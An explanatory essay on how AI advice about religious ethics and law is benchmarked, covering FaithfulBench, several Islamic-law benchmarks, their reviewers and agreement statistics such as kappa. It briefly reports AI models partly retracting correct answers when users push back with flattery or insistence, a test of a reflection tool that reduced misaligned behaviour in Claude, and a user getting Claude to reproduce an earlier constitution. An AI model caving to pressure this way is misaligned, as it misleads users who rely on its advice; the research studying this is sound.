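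Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, they found "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests. They published no figures in the May statement, and said they did not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. A tool that returned an irrelevant message would help separate the two. The interruption would matter more than the content of the commitments if such a tool worked equally well.

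The idea came out of a session with academics. There is no comparable account of what Anthropic did with advice from a priest, rabbi or monk. McGuire told Observer that he had suggested ways to make the model "more discerning", but the published constitution does not show which passages he influenced. Willison recalls that late in 2025 a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version of the constitution. Comparing it with the published text can show what changed but not who asked for the changes.

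The participants may not know either. Green said everyone at his session was keen to listen, but there was also a question of "what do we do with this information".

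## Who should check an AI system's answers on religious law and ethics

A company can turn religious advice into a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models or find out whether a change has helped. When the questions concern religious ethics, somebody has to decide which answers are right. The reviewer may be a cleric, a jurist or an academic, but other AI models now do much of this work.

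*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of this kind. It covers five models and 555 scenarios from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy. In each scenario, someone asks for advice on a decision, and the benchmark measures whether the model's advice upholds that person's faith.

### How FaithfulBench scores a conversation

The model answered the user, who then pushed back once in one of six ways, including flattery, insistence and a misquoted religious teaching. The researchers ran every conversation in three versions. In the first, they told the model nothing about the user's religion. In the second, they told it in one line that the user was, for example, a practising Catholic who wanted to live by the faith. In the third, they also gave it a short guide to the tradition's idea of good counsel.

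Two AI judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, scored each of the 49,950 conversations before and after the pushback. Advice scored +1 if a wise companion from the tradition would endorse it, −1 if it went against the tradition, and 0 if it was competent but took no position recognisable within the tradition. Written guidance for each scenario gave the judges the relevant religious texts and the direction good advice should take.

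Models given no information about the user scored lowest on Catholicism (−0.02 on average after the pushback) and Sunni Islam (−0.05), and highest on Buddhism (+0.49). The single line naming the faith raised the Sunni score to +0.45, and the guide raised it to +0.68. Even with the faith named, models partly retracted about one in six of their correct first answers after the pushback. Kadous and colleagues think that models default to the approach of secular therapy, such as treating guilt as something to relieve. They base this on their own reading of failed conversations and have not tested it formally.

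One of the Catholic scenarios shows how much an answer's score depends on the judge. A man is dying of pancreatic cancer in a place where assisted dying is legal. His only practising child holds the power to make medical decisions for him, and that child's two siblings favour an assisted death. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, told that the user was Catholic, explained that the Church cannot approve assisted dying, recommended palliative care and suggested calling a priest. Gemini, as judge, scored this answer +1. The user then asked Terra to set the faith aside and say what the sensible decision was. Terra replied that in secular medical ethics the father's own choice would carry great weight, and Gemini scored that answer −1 for validating an intrinsically evil act.

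A priest might well agree with that score. A scholar of religion could object that Terra had made a detached statement, saying what secular ethics implies because the user had asked for that. The two would agree about what the Church teaches but disagree about what an adviser owes a Catholic who asks for a secular answer. The researchers decided that question when they designed the scoring.

The two judges, Opus and Gemini, gave identical scores 75 per cent of the time and were within half a point of each other 94 per cent of the time. Gemini was also one of the five models being tested, but it rated its own advice only slightly higher than Opus did. This is good evidence that neither judge was erratic, but not that the guidance they used was right, because both had to follow the same guidance.

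### Where the right answers come from

Language models drafted the scenarios and guidance under the researchers' direction, usually from one main source for each tradition. For Judaism they chose *Mesillat Yesharim* ("The Path of the Upright"), an eighteenth-century guide to the virtues by Moshe Hayyim Luzzatto. The researchers rejected the *Shulhan Arukh*, a code of Jewish law that might seem the more obvious choice, because readers can't get accurate verdicts from any legal text without its commentaries and responsa, and because a code would turn every scenario into a legal problem.

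Both reasons are good. Rabbis drew very different conclusions from the code's passage on the woodchopper, and jurists tend to reduce ethics to law. But some questions are legal. A mother who asks whether she may carry her baby to synagogue on the Sabbath needs to know about the local eruv, which a book on watchfulness and humility doesn't cover. The guidance for individual scenarios can cite other authorities on such matters. Where rabbis disagree, it refers the user to his or her own rabbi. That is sensible advice, but the scores then provide little evidence of how accurately a model would report the disagreement.

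The Sunni scenarios avoid disputes in a similar way, by drawing on *Riyad al-Salihin*, a thirteenth-century collection of Qur'anic verses and hadiths on conduct that Muslims of every Sunni school read. Kadous and Olsen first wrote these 140 scenarios for an earlier benchmark, JaleesBench. For Catholicism the researchers used the Catechism, which carries a pope's authority, although its paragraphs do not all require the same response from Catholics.

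Protestants have no equivalent. They share a Bible, but each denomination has its own confession of faith. The researchers first wrote 100 scenarios for six families of denominations and gave the models one guide for all of them. With the guide, models averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 on the Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that the scores reflected which denomination the guide resembled, and dropped these scenarios from the results.

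In one test, an AI model answered 50 ordinary pastoral questions seven times, each time using only the authoritative texts of one tradition: Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal or Anabaptist. Two AI coders compared the answers without knowing which tradition each came from, and a third resolved their differences. The practical advice was the same for all seven traditions on 78 per cent of the questions, differed only in emphasis on 6 per cent, and differed in substance on 16 per cent, mainly about the use of force, oaths, money, the household, and rules for the body and the calendar.

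FaithfulBench includes 36 of the 39 questions with the same advice. The researchers dropped one because no tradition's texts addressed it and two because liberal and evangelical Protestants would have answered differently. The remaining norms are settled across Protestantism, so a competent pastor and a competent scholar ought to agree on them. The test doesn't cover questions such as whether a Mennonite may join the police.

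The 78 per cent figure may also be too high. One family of models wrote and compared all the answers, so some of the agreement could reflect what those models tend to write as sensible Protestant advice. The researchers checked their 36 questions against two evangelical statements of faith, and their reviewer pointed out that liberal Protestants would not accept these statements as representative.

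### Who reviewed FaithfulBench

The researchers named a reviewer for each tradition and described that person's standing.

| Tradition | Reviewer | Standing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni Islam | Waleed Kadous | Fifteen years of Islamic studies under the American scholar Jamaaluddin Zarabozo | Done |
| Judaism | Daniel Slate | Law degree and doctorate from Stanford; many years in Talmudic academies | Done |
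| Catholicism | Walter Scheirer | Co-author of a book on Catholic social teaching and technology; studies how AI models handle Catholic discourse | Done |
| Protestantism | Alexander Arnold | Doctorate in philosophy; a decade directing grants in philosophy and theology | Under way |
| Eastern Christianity, Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy | Benjamin Olsen | Byzantine-rite Catholic who has studied the sources of these traditions; co-wrote Microsoft's first Responsible AI Standard | Under way |

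All five co-wrote the benchmark, and they describe the reviews as a team audit, not an independent one. None is listed as holding a religious office. Kadous and Slate have the education closest to a jurist's, since both spent years learning from teachers within their traditions. Scheirer and Arnold are closer to theologians or philosophers.

Olsen is an outsider to at least two of his four traditions. He can check whether a Buddhist text says what the guidance claims, but he is less able to tell whether a practising Buddhist in Colombo or Taipei would recognise the advice. This second check is especially useful because the main source for Buddhism is the *Dhammapada*, an ancient collection of verses. The researchers chose it because most Buddhist schools know some version of it, not because it contains everything their members live by.

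Each reviewer reads the tradition's source document, its guide, a sample of ten scenarios and some of the AI judges' verdicts. The three finished reviews therefore covered 30 of the 264 scenarios in those traditions. Slate's review led to corrections in the Jewish guide and in the guidance for four scenarios. If all four came from his sample of ten, the 38 scenarios he didn't sample probably contain more mistakes.

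When the judges rescored the conversations with Slate's corrections, the average scores changed less than they do when the same judge scores the same conversations twice. The mistakes he found therefore hardly matter for comparing models, though they could matter much more to a user who gets advice based on one of them. A companion project, FaithfulWeights, already uses judges' scores to help train a model, which could learn any remaining mistakes as correct answers.

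### How other benchmarks wrote their answers

Five other benchmarks deal only with Islam, and most of their questions have short factual or legal answers. Reviewers can write or check the answer key for such a test, or they can grade models' answers against it. Writing or checking the key takes more knowledge of the tradition, because a grader can mark an answer wrong just by seeing that it differs from the key.

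An associate professor of law who specialises in Islamic jurisprudence wrote the 271 questions and answers behind *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) after reading 38 legal works from seven Sunni and Shi'i schools. The team expanded these into 718 test items. They did not ask a second expert to write answers for comparison, on the grounds that the first had taken them directly from authoritative books. That is a good justification for an item such as how many conditions Abu Hanifa set for a sale with payment in advance. He set six, but when a question wrongly said eight, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. The justification is weaker for items about the reason behind a ruling, since jurists can interpret the same page differently.

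Academics wrote the largest set of scholarly questions. In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), three professors of Islamic studies and a researcher with a master's degree produced 3,465 questions from 35 works, with an AI model drafting candidates. The benchmark is called IslamicTurathBench, after the Arabic word for the scholarly heritage. A trial run flagged 462 questions as possibly faulty. The experts reread these and corrected 112, including 12 multiple-choice questions with the wrong option marked as correct, which suggests that professors' work needs checking even in their own field.

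Gaben and colleagues used six books for jurisprudence, all from the Shafi'i school, and say they do not claim to cover every school. But a company that presented its model's jurisprudence score as a measure of how well the model knows Islamic law would be treating one school as all of Islamic law.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) presents FiqhQA, a benchmark of 120 questions in Arabic and English with a separate answer for each of the four Sunni schools. The answers are based on a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. For example, Hanafis and Malikis do not prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, but Shafi'is and Hanbalis do, so a model that gave a Hanafi the Shafi'i answer would be wrong.

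The team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several Hanafi entries in the answer key. When GPT-4o was later tested in English, 56 per cent of its answers on Hanafi law were fully correct, compared with 37 per cent on Maliki law. Atif and colleagues suspect that the internet contains more Hanafi material for models to learn from. Another possible reason is that the Hanafi answer key had fewer mistakes left.

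Some benchmarks try to exclude disagreement. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) describes IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 items made by having GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions so that each had a single short answer. The instructions to GPT-4.1 include a sample entry that says, citing a hadith, that Muslims must repeat ablution after eating camel meat. The Hanbali school requires this, but most jurists of the other three Sunni schools do not. A Hanafi jurist would therefore reject the sample answer, while a grader using the answer key would mark it correct.

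A benchmark can also omit who issued a ruling. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test of Arabic financial knowledge, bases its fatwa questions on fatwas from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries. An AI model shortened the fatwas and removed the scholars' names, though the researchers kept the web address of each source. Muslim institutions disagree about fixed returns on bank deposits, so a reader of two shortened fatwas might see a contradiction without realizing that they came from two muftis with different followers.

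### How people checked the grading

All six teams used AI judges for at least some open-ended answers, and most also had people check a sample. The agreement figures come from different tasks, so a higher figure doesn't mean one group of reviewers is better than another.

| Benchmark | Reviewers | Sample | Agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmahjub and colleagues | Two independent experts in Islamic law | 140 answers to the harder questions | Kappa 0.73 for correctness, 0.72 for invented content |
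| Atif and colleagues | Two annotators for each language | 96 answers | Alpha 0.82 in English, 0.69 in Arabic |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Human annotators | 200 answers | Kappa 0.51 |
| Elbadry and colleagues | Two expert Arabic annotators | 200 answers from three tasks, one of them fatwas | Kappa 0.84 |
| Gaben and colleagues | The benchmark's own experts | 462 flagged questions and reference answers | Alpha 0.81 |
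| Kadous and colleagues | Co-authors | Ten scenarios in each of three traditions | No figure, with one reviewer for each tradition |

The two experts who worked for Elmahjub and colleagues had the clearest qualifications for grading. They knew Arabic and Islamic legal reasoning, did not communicate with each other, and could not see the AI judge's scores. Bhatia and colleagues recruited people through a company to label the questions by topic and difficulty, and required a bachelor's degree and fluency in Arabic and English. Those qualifications are enough to sort questions but not to decide whether a disputed ruling is correct. Three professors answered part of IslamicTurathBench from memory, but only to provide a human score for comparison.

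None of these teams reports asking clerics and academics to grade the same answers. "Expert in Islamic law" could describe a mufti, a law professor or someone who is both. Readers therefore cannot tell from the figures whether clerics and academics would approve different answers.

### What an agreement figure measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which two reviewers give the same verdict. This percentage can be misleading, because two people who approve most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

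Here is an invented example. A jurist and an academic each review the same 100 answers:

| | Academic approves | Academic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Jurist approves** | 60 | 5 |
| **Jurist rejects** | 20 | 15 |

They agree on 75 answers. The jurist approves 65 in all and the academic 80. If they had handed out those approvals at random, they would both have approved about 52 answers (0.65 × 0.80 × 100) and both rejected about 7 (0.35 × 0.20 × 100), so chance alone would produce 59 agreements. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

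kappa = (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.39

The two reviewers agree 75 per cent of the time, which is only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Percentage agreement is easy to confuse with kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Elmahjub and colleagues report a kappa of 0.816 between their experts and the AI judge, then restate it as 81.6 per cent.

Krippendorff's alpha, the other measure in the table, also corrects for chance. Atif and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat values of at least 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. By that rough standard, the kappa of 0.51 for IslamicFaithQA is low, especially since its questions are meant to have only one answer. But kappa can also be low when nearly all the answers deserve the same grade, so the figure does not prove that the annotators were careless.

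Two graders who mark a hundred answers to the question about camel meat, using the sample entry as their key, could reach a kappa of 1 while both failing every model that gave the Hanafi ruling. Their agreement would show that they applied the key consistently, but only someone who knows the schools of Islamic law can tell whether the key is right.

### Scoring four things separately

A low kappa shows that reviewers disagreed but not what they disagreed about, which is hard to find out afterwards if each answer has only a single score. In one FaithfulBench scenario, a new employee's weekly client call clashes with Friday prayers, and he has decided to pray alone at his desk. The answer from Inkling, a Thinking Machines model, correctly described the Friday prayer as a separate communal obligation, then left it to him alone to decide whether missing it was acceptable. Gemini scored the answer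 −1 and Opus scored it −0.5.

A historian of Islamic law might approve Inkling's answer because it describes the obligation accurately, while a mufti might reject it because it presents a duty as a preference. If each gave the answer a single score, they would seem to disagree about Islam, though they could hold the same view of the law.

The guidance for the case of the dying father has the opposite problem. Under it, an answer that only says the Church forbids euthanasia and tells the user to ask a priest can score at most 0, because it states the ruling correctly but without care. An answer that takes no position also gets 0, so a developer cannot tell from the score whether the model needs better doctrine or more kindness.

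Elbadry and colleagues have a more detailed scheme for fatwa answers. Their AI judge checks whether an answer matches the reference ruling, keeps its conditions, is correct, uses clear Arabic and has a basis in the sources, but then combines everything into one score out of ten. Elmahjub and colleagues score correctness and invented content separately, which is more informative.

It would be useful to give answers on religious ethics four separate scores. Attribution measures whether the statements credited to people and books really come from them. Range of views measures whether the answer includes the other opinions the user ought to know about. Ruling measures whether the answer correctly states what a follower of a particular school or authority must do. Pastoral fit measures whether this user could make good use of the answer in their situation.

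Suppose the invented jurist and academic had scored their 100 answers this way, and each rejected answer had one main fault:

| Main fault | Both reject | Only the jurist rejects | Only the academic rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Range of views | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ruling | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Pastoral fit | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The totals and the kappa of 0.39 are the same as before, but the two reviewers turn out to agree completely about attribution. The academic rejected five answers for presenting one school's view as the only one, a problem the jurist either had not noticed or did not mind. The jurist rejected 14 for listing several opinions when the user's own school had decided the question, and six more for being no help to someone in distress.

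Each fault needs a different remedy. Anyone who reads the language can settle a dispute about attribution by checking the source. If the jurist thinks a missing opinion is too obscure to include, the academic can say who holds it and how many people follow them. If the reviewers disagree about a ruling, the developers would have to ask a second jurist from the same school, because the first may have been mistaken or the school may be divided. A hospital chaplain may be a better judge of pastoral fit than either reviewer.

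Some Muslim institutions want more than tests of sample answers. Elmahjub and colleagues report that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet what AI systems produce on religious matters, and that a council of Nahdlatul Ulama, an Indonesian Muslim organisation, forbids chatbots to issue fatwas. A Saudi "fatwa robot" gives only fatwas that scholars have already approved, and connects users to a living scholar for anything else. These demands make most sense for rulings, since a mufti has no advantage over a librarian in checking a page number. No scholar could read every answer a popular chatbot gives in a day.

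Real reviewers might not divide as neatly as the invented ones. To find out, researchers could ask several jurists and several academics to score the same answers without seeing each other's scores. They would need more than one of each because if a Hanafi mufti disagreed with a professor who specialises in Shafi'i law, nobody could tell whether the cause was their profession or their school of law.
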